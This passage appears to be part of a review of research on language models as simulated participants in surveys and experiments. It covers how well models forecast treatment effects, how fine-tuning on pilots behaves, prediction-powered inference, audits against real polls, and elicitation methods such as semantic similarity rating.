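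This is a strict test of personas because the transcript already shows how the participant has behaved. After 50 trials, someone's age adds little to what their choices show about whether they learn slowly. The persona may have helped more at the start of the session, but the first few responses have little weight in an average over the whole transcript. The test therefore shows that a persona adds almost nothing to a record of the person's choices in the same task. It does not measure how useful a persona is in a new study, where no such record exists.

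## Predicting the effects of interventions

Experimenters usually want to know what an intervention changed, not what each participant answered. Simulated participants should suit this purpose, because a treatment effect is a difference between group averages, where errors about individuals can cancel out. But most treatment effects are small, so a simulation can predict every group's average almost correctly and still miss the difference between them.

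### Accurate rates, missing effect

In a hypothetical trial, 70% of the control group get vaccinated, compared with 75% of people who are offered a payment. A simulation that predicts 40% and 45% is 30 points too low for both groups but predicts the effect of the payment exactly. A simulation that predicts 72.5% for both groups is within 2.5 points of each rate but implies that the payment has no effect.

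Fine-tuning on individual answers does little to correct the second simulation. If the groups are equally large, a model that predicts the correct rate for each group has an average penalty (−log p) of 0.587, compared with 0.588 for a model that predicts the overall rate for both. The trial is run to measure the five-point difference between the groups, but learning that difference lowers the penalty by only about 0.3%. Learning the overall vaccination rate and which kinds of people get vaccinated lowers it far more.

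### GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments

The best-known favorable evidence comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 answered each experiment's questions in the role of many different Americans, and the predicted effect was the difference between its average answers in two conditions. Across 476 treatment effects, the predicted and observed effects correlated at 0.85. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90. Even a perfect forecast of the true effects would correlate below 1, because the observed effects contain sampling error.

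The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in Nature in July 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The working paper had described GPT-4 as equaling or surpassing human forecasters, but the final version describes it as about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's forecasts combined with people's were more accurate than either alone.

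GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Exaggerating every effect by the same factor doesn't change a correlation. The exaggeration may not matter to a researcher choosing between two messages, but it matters a great deal for planning a study, because the sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. A researcher who relied on a forecast of twice the real effect would recruit only a quarter of the participants needed.

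The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions in one large experiment. Its predictions for 606 effects correlated less strongly with the actual results than in the main archive, though the correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies may be harder to predict because their interventions share a goal and often differ little in their effects. In a collection of unrelated experiments, a forecaster can also achieve a higher correlation by knowing which topics produce large effects.

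Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested forecasts of 276 such experiments and reported about 78% accuracy, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the accuracy of a simple rule, such as always guessing that the intervention works.

Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, asked the stricter question of whether a simulated study would lead researchers to the same conclusions as the original. They reran 154 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4 in place of participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of 618 main effects, but only 47% of 138 interaction effects, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and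 most of its effects were too large. Where the original study had found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time.

Loss of spread inflates effect sizes, so it could also cause many of these false positives. With 100 people in each group, a one-point difference between the groups is far from significant if the standard deviation is 20 (t = 0.35), but highly significant if it is 2 (t = 3.5).

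### When more realistic answers give worse effects

Researchers who simulate a new experiment have no real effects to compare with their predictions, so they can check only whether the simulated answers resemble human answers. Many assume that a simulation passing this check will also predict effects well. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this assumption on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment compared 11 interventions meant to change people's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and their willingness to do a tedious task that funded tree planting.

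GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each participant's answers from a profile and the text of the intervention. Their average error was 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23.0 and 23.7 points of two regressions fitted to human answers. But their error in estimating treatment effects was 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4.

Li and Ji then chose prompts using only answers from the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The prompt with the lowest error on those answers showed the model real responses from six similar people, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error in predicting effects on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs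 and then to their behavior, made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine combinations, but the check on control-group answers did not consistently favor it.

The models did worst at predicting behavior, apparently because they inferred it from attitudes. Among real participants, belief in climate change barely correlated with tree planting (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. The researchers also rewrote three of the interventions. When they reversed the argument of a message about the scientific consensus, the predicted effect on beliefs fell by about 4.5 points, as it should. The predicted effect on tree planting fell by only 1.3 points, and when they removed the persuasive part instead, it rose by 3.5 points.

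These are small models that developers have since replaced. Li and Ji did not fine-tune any of them, though a researcher with a pilot study could.

### Two vaccination trials

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (December 1, 2026). They simulated two completed field trials that had tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination and had confirmed the results in official records.

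In Ghana, researchers assigned 234 villages to one of four short videos: a placebo, a health message, or one of two offers, of about $3 or $10, to anyone who got vaccinated within six weeks. In Sweden, they assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments: a payment of 200 kronor (about $24), one of three nudges, or no reminders.

Batistoni and colleagues set aside 20% of each trial as a pilot and 60% as a held-out sample, and kept the remaining 20% for a later step. The models read a description of the trial, a participant's profile and the treatment, and the probability they gave to "Yes" was the forecast that this person would get vaccinated. Four open models (OLMo 2 7B and 32B, and Qwen3 8B and 32B) went through four training protocols:

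1. no further training;
2. fine-tuning on a corpus of 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys;
3. fine-tuning on the pilot;
4. fine-tuning on the corpus and then on the pilot.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o without further training. The table compares the forecasts with the held-out results, in percentage points. To calculate the typical error, the researchers squared the errors for all the treatments in a trial, averaged them and took the square root. The ranges cover the four open models.

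| Forecast | Effect of the Swedish payment | Typical error, Sweden | Typical error, Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in the held-out sample | 4.7 | – | – |
| Open models, untuned | 0.2 to 8.4 | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 4.2 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Corpus only | −5.0 to 45.1 | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Pilot only | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Corpus, then pilot | 0.9 to 4.1 | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
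| The pilot's own estimates, no model | 2.6 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| "No effect", no model | 0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Without the pilot, the models were unreliable. Their predicted vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points, and the four corpus-tuned models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the Swedish payment. The untuned OLMo 2 7B did well on the Swedish effects because it predicted almost no effect of any treatment, and most of the real effects were small. It predicted that about 2% of people in every group would get vaccinated, far below the real rates.

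The corpus could hardly have taught the models that cash incentives change behavior. It included only two cash incentives with a recorded behavior. One raised vaccination by one point, and the other seemed to lower it by 14 points because of a labeling error that the researchers discovered after the runs. The corpus results are therefore weak evidence about what models could learn from a good collection of experiments. The corpus-tuned models' predictions did depend heavily on wording. In three of the four models, the treatment text explained 61 to 72% of the variation in predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in what people did.

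Fine-tuning on the pilot brought most of the predicted vaccination rates within sampling error of the real ones, but the predicted effects came from the pilot. In Sweden, the raw difference between the payment and control groups was 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models trained on it predicted effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points. The pilot was too small to estimate effects reliably. If its 1,657 people were divided equally among six groups, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of nearly four points, almost as large as the real effect.

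In Ghana, the models memorized which pilot villages got vaccinated, which was of little use for predicting vaccination elsewhere. The prompt named each participant's village, and village names accounted for 96 to 99% of the variation in the predictions of the models trained only on the pilot. In the pilot, the villages offered $10 had, by chance, vaccination rates 6.9 points lower than the placebo villages. In the held-out villages, the same offer appeared to raise vaccination by 11.2 points.

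The held-out results are noisy too, which limits what the study can show about treatment effects. According to Batistoni and colleagues, someone who knew the true effects could still have a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. All the pilot-tuned models fall within these limits, and so does the forecast of no effect, so a model that had learned the true effects might have scored no better than one that had learned nothing. The stronger evidence that the models copied the pilot is that their predicted effects followed its differences, including those due to chance.

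Two untuned models reproduced published trial results, but both came out after the trials were published and may have been trained on those results. GPT-4o's estimate of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment matches the published estimate for the whole trial, and Qwen3 32B ranked the Ghanaian treatments in the same order as the published paper. Training on a paper doesn't guarantee success, though, since the Swedish paper is in OLMo 2's public training data and neither OLMo model reproduced its results.

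All the models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether base models would have done better. Batistoni and colleagues suggest a different kind of training data, in which each record describes an intervention, its setting and its effects. Chiron's virtual respondents, which reproduce published treatment effects, come close to this.

### Using predictions to sharpen a real trial

A biased model can still be useful if researchers combine its predictions with human data, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The method needs two groups of real people. Researchers measure the outcomes of the labeled group, but know only the profile and assigned treatment of each person in the unlabeled group.

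To estimate a vaccination rate, researchers would proceed as follows:

1. Measure the labeled group's vaccination rate, ȳ.
2. Have the model predict the probability of vaccination for everyone. Call the average prediction f̄₁ in the labeled group and f̄₂ in the unlabeled group.
3. Adjust the measured rate by the difference between the two averages: estimate = ȳ + ω(f̄₂ − f̄₁).

Suppose 60 of 100 labeled people got vaccinated, while the model predicted an average of 50% for them and 54% for 300 unlabeled people. With ω = 1, the estimate is 60 + (54 − 50) = 64%. The model's predictions were ten points too low for the labeled group, but this does not bias the estimate if both groups are random samples of the same population, because the error is then the same on average in both and cancels out. The predictions only adjust for the labeled group happening to include slightly fewer people likely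 to get vaccinated.

The weight ω controls how much the predictions count. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, σ_f that of the predictions, ρ the correlation between them, n the number of labeled people and N the number of unlabeled people, the variance of the estimate is

σ²/n − 2ωρσσ_f/n + ω²σ_f²(1/n + 1/N).

Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives ω = (ρσ/σ_f) · N/(n + N), and the variance becomes

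(σ²/n) · [1 − ρ²N/(n + N)].

If ρ is zero, ω is also zero, and the researchers get their ordinary estimate. Otherwise, the effective size of the labeled group grows by a factor of 1/[1 − ρ²N/(n + N)].

Batistoni and colleagues applied a version of the method that works for treatment effects and for trials that assign whole villages. They used the 20% they had kept back as the labeled group and the 60% held-out sample as the unlabeled group, so N/(n + N) was 0.75. For treatment effects, ρ measures how well the predictions track outcomes after the trial's regression accounts for characteristics such as age and income. A correlation of 0.3 increases the effective sample by 7%, and 0.4 increases it by 14%. Doubling it would require a correlation of 0.82.

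In Sweden, the models trained only on the pilot had correlations of 0.29 to 0.39 and increased the effective sample size by 6 to 15%. A 15% increase is equivalent to adding about 250 participants to the 1,657 labeled ones. Untuned GPT-4o increased the effective sample size by 6 to 11% even though it got the vaccination rates wrong, because it ranked people fairly well by how likely they were to get vaccinated.

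But the Swedish questionnaire included four questions about attitudes to vaccination, and a simple regression on those four answers gained 9 to 15%, within three percentage points of the best language model for every treatment. The models used the informative answers in the profile but added almost nothing to them. In Ghana, where the profiles contained no such questions, the researchers could not distinguish any gain from zero. They estimate that spreading the labeled participants over more villages would have cut the standard error by 31 to 41%, a far larger benefit than any model provided.

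The method works better with the model's probabilities than with simulated participants who each answer "Yes" or "No." When Batistoni and colleagues replaced each probability with an answer drawn from it, the average gain from the pilot-tuned models fell from 10% to 2%. The random draw hides the difference between someone with a 60% chance of getting vaccinated and someone with a 90% chance.

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several estimators of this type improve an experiment's precision. They also provide software for dividing a budget between human data and model predictions.

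### Fine-tuning on 30 people

A pilot may be much smaller than the Swedish one. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers from as few as 30 people. The answers came from an unpublished dataset of 929 Americans, who played robbers choosing between two beaches with buried treasure. A queen announced, perhaps falsely, where she had put new security. Participants estimated the chance that the security was at the first beach, the second or both, then chose a beach to rob or gave up. The experiment had eight versions, with different announcements and treasure values.

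Untuned GPT-4.1 gave only 19 different sets of estimates in 929 simulations, compared with 340 among people. It also nearly always robbed the beach it rated most likely to be protected, which people did only 24.7% of the time. Training on 30 people from one version restored the variety and made the model rob that beach less than half as often. All the tuned models' answer distributions were also at least twice as close to the human ones by Jensen–Shannon distance.

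The researchers then ran the original study's regressions on the simulated data. Most of these regressions test how people's beliefs relate to what they do. In the human data, 13 of the 22 coefficients were significant. "Balanced" samples drew as equally as possible from ethnic groups.

| Training data | Different sets of estimates | Significant coefficients recovered, with the right sign | False positives |
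|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| About 30 people, random | 374 | 0 of 13 | 1 of 9 |
| About 30 people, balanced | 244 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 9 |
| About 115 people, random | 291 | 9 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| About 115 people, balanced | 278 | 10 of 13 | 3 of 9 |
| About 230 people, random | 308 | 7 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| About 230 people, balanced | 338 | 9 of 13 | 6 of 9 |

(The untuned model never gave up, so the researchers could estimate only 14 of its coefficients.)

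The model trained on 30 randomly chosen people gave more varied answers than the humans did but recovered none of the 13 relationships. How much answers vary is evidently much easier to learn from a few people than how beliefs relate to actions. Recovering all 13 is too strict a standard, because a new sample of 929 people would probably miss some of them too. The models trained on more people did considerably better, although doubling the number from 115 to 230 didn't improve the results further.

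Wang, Hunt and their co-authors recommend such models for testing questionnaires and planning sample sizes, where realistic spread is useful, but not for drawing conclusions about people.

### How people change their minds

Some researchers simulate interventions on whole social networks, such as attempts to reduce polarization. The simulated people read each other's messages and update their opinions over many rounds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (July 2026) tested one such update. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, the participants read three Reddit comments and gave their opinion again, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

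Six models simulated each participant from their first opinion, demographic details and personality scores. Only Llama-3.3-70B showed a significant overall bias. Overall bias is a weak test, because errors in opposite directions cancel. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest bias, at 0.01 points, but the second-largest average error, at 0.82. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average error (0.64), ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (0.68) and GPT-5.2 (0.73). A useful comparison would be a forecast that nobody changes their mind, which would be exactly right for everyone who kept their first opinion.

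People kept their first opinion more often than the models predicted, but those who changed their opinion changed it more than predicted. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were barely correlated with the participants' rankings (−0.04 to 0.02). Participants also disagreed with each other about the comments, so even a good model might not have scored very high.

When the six models had to guess participants' first opinions from the demographic and personality details, all of them got the distribution wrong, and their predictions of the second opinions were then significantly biased. This is a serious problem for simulations with many rounds, because each round starts from the opinions the model produced in the previous one. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, used 12 models to replicate an established study of opinions in social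 networks. These models also failed to reproduce people's initial beliefs, and they then conformed to those around them more than people do.

Pohl and colleagues also found that the models gave too many neutral answers, and suspected that post-training had made them too agreeable. They tested the OLMo 3 models at successive stages of post-training, but accuracy showed no general trend.

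## Audits of current models against real surveys

Most people who use simulated participants never train a model. They give a commercial assistant a persona and a question, and hope that each new release will answer more like a person. Audits test this by asking models and people the same questions. They nearly always use assistants as released, so they show what researchers get today without fine-tuning, but a failure is weak evidence of what fine-tuning on human data could achieve. For example, Llama-2-7B predicted responses to Pew's questions little better than assuming an even split across the answer options, until Suh and colleagues trained it on other Pew questions.

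### What has changed since ChatGPT 3.5

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large audits. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas with demographic and political details and asked how each persona felt about various social and political groups. The average answers were close to those in the American National Election Studies. But the simulated answers varied less than the real ones, and regressions on them often gave different coefficients. This is a serious problem for political scientists because they mostly use such surveys to study relationships, such as how much warmer older people feel toward the police than younger people with the same politics.

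In an audit published two years later, the Pew Research Center built digital twins from survey-takers' profile information and compared the twins' answers with the results of high-quality opinion polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith 2026, part 2). The loss of spread that Bisbee and colleagues found in a model from the first years of ChatGPT was therefore still present in 2026.

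Bisbee's averages were good and Pew's were not, but the questions differed, so the comparison doesn't show that simulation has become less accurate. Surveys have asked Americans for decades how they feel about well-known groups, so a model can learn the typical answers from published results. In Verasight's test of a digital-twin system called THESEUS, the simulation came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. An audit that consists mainly of familiar questions will therefore overstate simulation's accuracy on the questions a researcher would want to simulate.

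Verasight also tried newer models, combinations of models and live news in the prompt. None of these helped, and some made the answers worse. *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes an earlier test against a survey of 1,500 adults. The researchers switched to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and added each person's voting record and a question about their attitudes, but accuracy did not reliably improve.

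Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations fail. Pew conducts polls but does not sell them, and it holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Park's study offers evidence of progress, since Claude Opus 5.5 predicted individuals' survey answers a few percentage points better than GPT-4o did with the same people and questions.

Election results provide a benchmark that does not depend on a survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic polls with the results of 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic polls and 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day. With only 14 races, a difference of this size could easily be luck.

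### How group errors disappear in the total

Errors are usually larger for subgroups than for the whole population. In Verasight's first audit, synthetic estimates for common political questions came within four points of the overall results, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest, according to the company's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. THESEUS was off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

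A model's overall estimate can be more accurate than its estimate for any single group because errors in opposite directions cancel. The table shows hypothetical levels of support for a policy among three groups of equal size.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Overall | Average group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | – |
| Differences too small | 65% | 50% | 35% | 50% | 10 points |
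| Differences too large | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 10 points |
| Survey average for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 points |

Both kinds of error occur in practice. THESEUS pulled every party toward an even split, while Pew's twins made groups look more different than they are. These findings could both hold if, as Ratto (2026) suggests in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, models shrink differences between groups on some topics and exaggerate them on others.

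Ratto's audit, published in December 2026 and among the broadest, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics from health to crime. The personas described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models also rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most, and sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

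Real models can do worse than the survey average at estimating a group's answers, even though both simulations in the invented table do better. Suppose a group is d points away from the average, and a model gets the average right but places the group k × d points away from it. The model's error is |k − 1| × |d|, while the error from using the survey average is |d|. The model does worse only if k is above 2 or below 0, meaning that it more than doubles the real difference or gets its direction wrong. A model that only shrinks the difference cannot do worse than the average.

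A model can also do worse than the survey average because it gets the overall level wrong. If three groups are really at 52, 50 and 48%, a model that puts them at 57, 55 and 53% gets every difference between groups right but is off by 5 points for each group. The survey average is off by only 1.3 points on average. In this respect the comparison is unfair to the model, which isn't given the real average. The same is true of Ahn's comparison with the item mean.

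Still, the survey average is not a hard baseline to beat. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a prediction's accuracy as the number of people in a group a researcher would have to interview to do equally well. In a set of new polls, using the overall result to predict a party group's answers was as accurate as interviewing 11 of its members. For 20 demographic and political groups in the General Social Survey, it was as accurate as interviewing 36 people per group. On a question that divides a group evenly, a random sample of 36 people has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If Ratto's surveys are similar, the three models' predictions about a group were less accurate than a few dozen interviews would be.

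### What models know once they have the average

A researcher who has already run a survey and wants only a breakdown by group can put the overall result into the prompt. This removes the model's errors about the overall level but keeps its information about the groups. In the party data from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3.8-27B then did better than a baseline that used the overall result for every group, and their estimates were worth 14 and 20 interviews, respectively. The three smallest open models fell to between 3 and 9 interviews, below that baseline.

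The strongest commercial models look better still. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on recently released opinion surveys, including 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to be sampling noise. In 14 to 20% of these cases, the models predicted exactly the national figure for the group. When they predicted a different figure, it was on the correct side of the national one 87 to 88% of the time. Counting predictions equal to the national figure as half right, the models scored 79 to 83%, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

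The same paper presents a model built for the task. It scored 84%, but its lead over the two Claude models is mostly within the margin of error, and both Claude models were more accurate on new questions. On those questions, about 3 to 4% of the Claude models' predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones, compared with about 5% for the specialized model. So the best general assistants can now compete with a specialized simulator without being trained for the task, at least when they are given the national figure to start from.

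This is consistent with Ratto's findings. A model may correctly predict that a group leans left of the national average and still get both the average and the size of the lean wrong. The direction is the easiest part of a group difference to predict, and even a model that exaggerates the difference can get it right.

The errors also vary across social groups. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Park and colleagues found that people with little education also change their answers more between surveys, but this explains little of the lower accuracy, because individuals' random changes mostly cancel out in a group average. However, small groups have noisier averages in the human data, which would make any prediction look worse.

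The models in Ratto's study erased differences between groups in reports of lived experience, such as access to services, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity on some questions. We would expect a similar pattern from Wang and colleagues' argument about outsiders' text, because many people write about what the poor or the uneducated believe, while fewer write from experience about failing to get a doctor's appointment.

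### Why a longer persona may not help

One possible remedy for caricature is to tell the model more about the person. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested how 14 models use such information, drawing on two US surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. The researchers gave the models a respondent's answers to other questions along with a demographic profile, and reassigned the profiles to different respondents. Differences between simulated groups depended more on the assigned profile than on the person whose answers the model received. For example, a model given a Catholic's answers with the label "Protestant" would tend to respond as it does for Protestants.

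The answers in the prompt came from the same survey as the ones the models had to predict, so the two sets were closely related. The paper warns that models may rely on the label even more when the questions are new, but adds that a model fine-tuned on survey answers may do better.

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products and also interviewed them, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. It then simulated the respondents with no information about them, with their demographics, and with their demographics plus interview transcripts. Prolific said that more detailed personas made the synthetic polls worse. The company has a financial interest in this result because it earns its money from human participants, but the result is plausible, even though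 Park's interviews made predictions more accurate.

The two studies measured different things. Park scored predictions person by person, while a poll depends on the distribution of answers. Using the best guess for each person makes that distribution too narrow. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that on the 2022 General Social Survey, prompts that increased agreement with individual answers could make the distribution fit less well.

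The usefulness of a persona may also depend on the question. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose that personas help most where people disagree. If 95% of the public gives the same answer, an assistant model will probably give that answer without a persona, and adding details about the person can only make it less accurate. If people are divided, the model needs to know something about each person to predict their answer. Earlier studies of how people label texts had suggested instead that personas work better where people mostly agree.

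To investigate, the researchers used the World Values Survey in the United States and Germany, together with each country's own general social survey. They tested six models on 20 questions from each of the four surveys. They needed a measure of disagreement that takes the order of the answers into account, which entropy does not. On a scale from 1 to 5, entropy is the same whether half the people answer 1 and half answer 5, or half answer 3 and half answer 4. The researchers therefore used a measure called dissention:

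Dis = −Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − μ|/w),

where pᵢ is the share of people who give answer xᵢ, μ is the mean answer and w is the width of the scale, here 4. In the first case every answer is 2 points from the mean, so each logarithm is log₂ 0.5 and the dissention is 1, the maximum. In the second case every answer is half a point from the mean, and the dissention is only 0.19.

They also chose the persona's details separately for each question, either from correlations in the survey data or by asking a language model which details would help. Earlier research they review supports being selective. Hwang and co-authors found that using only the three past opinions most similar to the target question gave predictions as good as using a person's demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. Other researchers found that irrelevant details, such as a favorite color, can considerably lower a model's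 performance.

### Repeating an answer and getting it right

Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested whether a simulated survey gives the same results when it is repeated a week later. Their survey on plant-based alternatives to meat had 123 variables, and they ran it in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and recruited three samples of people through Prolific, for a total of 11,648 observations. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research center's blog, summarizes the results.

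The researchers created respondents in three ways. In the simplest, they asked the model for a whole batch in one prompt. In the second, they built respondents one after another. In the third, they asked for a small, deliberately varied set of personas, then expanded it into a larger sample.

| Source of the answers | Average pass rate for consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole batch | 0.59 |
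| One respondent after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

By this measure, the best simulation was about as consistent as real people, but its answers often differed from theirs. Average alignment with the human samples stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate ways of creating respondents did much less to improve it.

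Statisticians call the first property reliability and the second validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high is perfectly reliable, and weighing the flour ten times will not reveal the problem. For a simulated average, the expected squared error has two parts:

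expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Repeating the simulation or adding simulated participants reduces the variance of the estimates but not their bias. When Verasight increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a poll of real people, the same increase would cut the standard error on an evenly divided question from 2.2 to 0.7 points. Nearly all of the simulation's error must therefore have been bias.

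A large sample and nearly identical results in three successive weeks can therefore mislead. They are normally good reasons to trust a survey of people, provided that the recruitment was sound, but a language model can easily produce both. Jahn and colleagues also found that demographics and broad preferences were easier to reproduce than opinions of products, multi-question scales and relationships between variables. Market researchers are usually paying for the last three.

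### Written reactions instead of numbers

Some of the failures come from how researchers question the models. The best evidence is *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), a study by the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. The study used 57 US surveys in which 9,300 people had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a proposed personal-care product. Without training GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash for the task, the researchers gave both models the same product descriptions and had them answer as consumers with given demographic characteristics.

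When the researchers asked for a number, GPT-4o favored the middle of the scale and rarely chose the ends. Its average rating was about 3, while people's was around 4. So the researchers let the model write instead. Popular AI (2026), in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, explains the method, called semantic similarity rating:

1. The simulated consumer describes its reaction in ordinary language, for example "I like the ingredients, but I would need a lower price."
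2. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, compares the reaction with five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale.
3. A formula converts the five similarities into probabilities for the five ratings.

One simple conversion is to subtract the smallest similarity from all five and rescale the results to sum to 100%. If the similarities are 0.50, 0.55, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.52, this turns a single comment about toothpaste into probabilities of 0, 12, 48, 36 and 5% (rounded) for ratings 1 to 5, with an average rating of 3.3.

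The table compares the methods. A distribution similarity of 1 is a perfect match. The next column gives the correlation between the products' average simulated and average human ratings, and the last column divides that correlation by a human benchmark.

| Model and method | Distribution similarity | Correlation across products | Share of human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number, product shown as image | 0.26 | 0.66 | 82% |
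| GPT-4o, number, product described in text | 0.36 | 0.72 | 90% |
| GPT-4o, written reaction, product shown as image | 0.88 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written reaction, no demographics | 0.91 | – | about 50% |

The written reactions raised the distribution similarity from 0.26 to 0.88 with the same model and images. So GPT-4o could imagine customers who weren't lukewarm, even though its ratings were narrow. In SimBench, too, the percentages that assistants wrote predicted opinion far better than the probabilities of their own answers did.

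The study's best-known result is that its method reached 90% of human test-retest reliability. Nobody took a survey twice. The researchers estimated reliability by repeatedly splitting the human respondents into two halves and correlating the halves' average ratings of the products. The figures in the table imply that this correlation was about 0.80, and the method's 0.72 is 90% of that. The 90% is therefore a ratio of two correlations, not an accuracy rate.

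The best possible score is above 100%. A perfect forecast of the products' true averages would contain no chance errors, so it would correlate at √0.80, or about 0.89, with one half of the respondents and score around 111%. GPT-4o also reached 90% by giving numbers directly, when it read a description of the product instead of seeing an image. The conversion mainly helps by producing a realistic distribution, which this score does not measure.

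Even the distribution needs some caution. The researchers adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method might do less well on new ones. In the last row of the table, which leaves out demographics, every simulated consumer of a product had the same prompt, yet the answers had the most realistic distribution of all. Much of that spread must come from the conversion and from random variation in the model's text rather than from differences between kinds of customer. Without demographics, the simulation also lost much of its ability to rank the products.

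The human ratings also record only what people said about hypothetical purchases of one type of product. Colgate-Palmolive would save money if simulations could replace consumer panels, and PyMC Labs could sell the method to clients, so independent tests matter. Popular AI reports one by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions, in which simulated and real consumers chose the same brand about 79% of the time. Written reactions also improved the shape of the distribution in that test, but the simulated consumers were still too positive about brands and too similar to each other.

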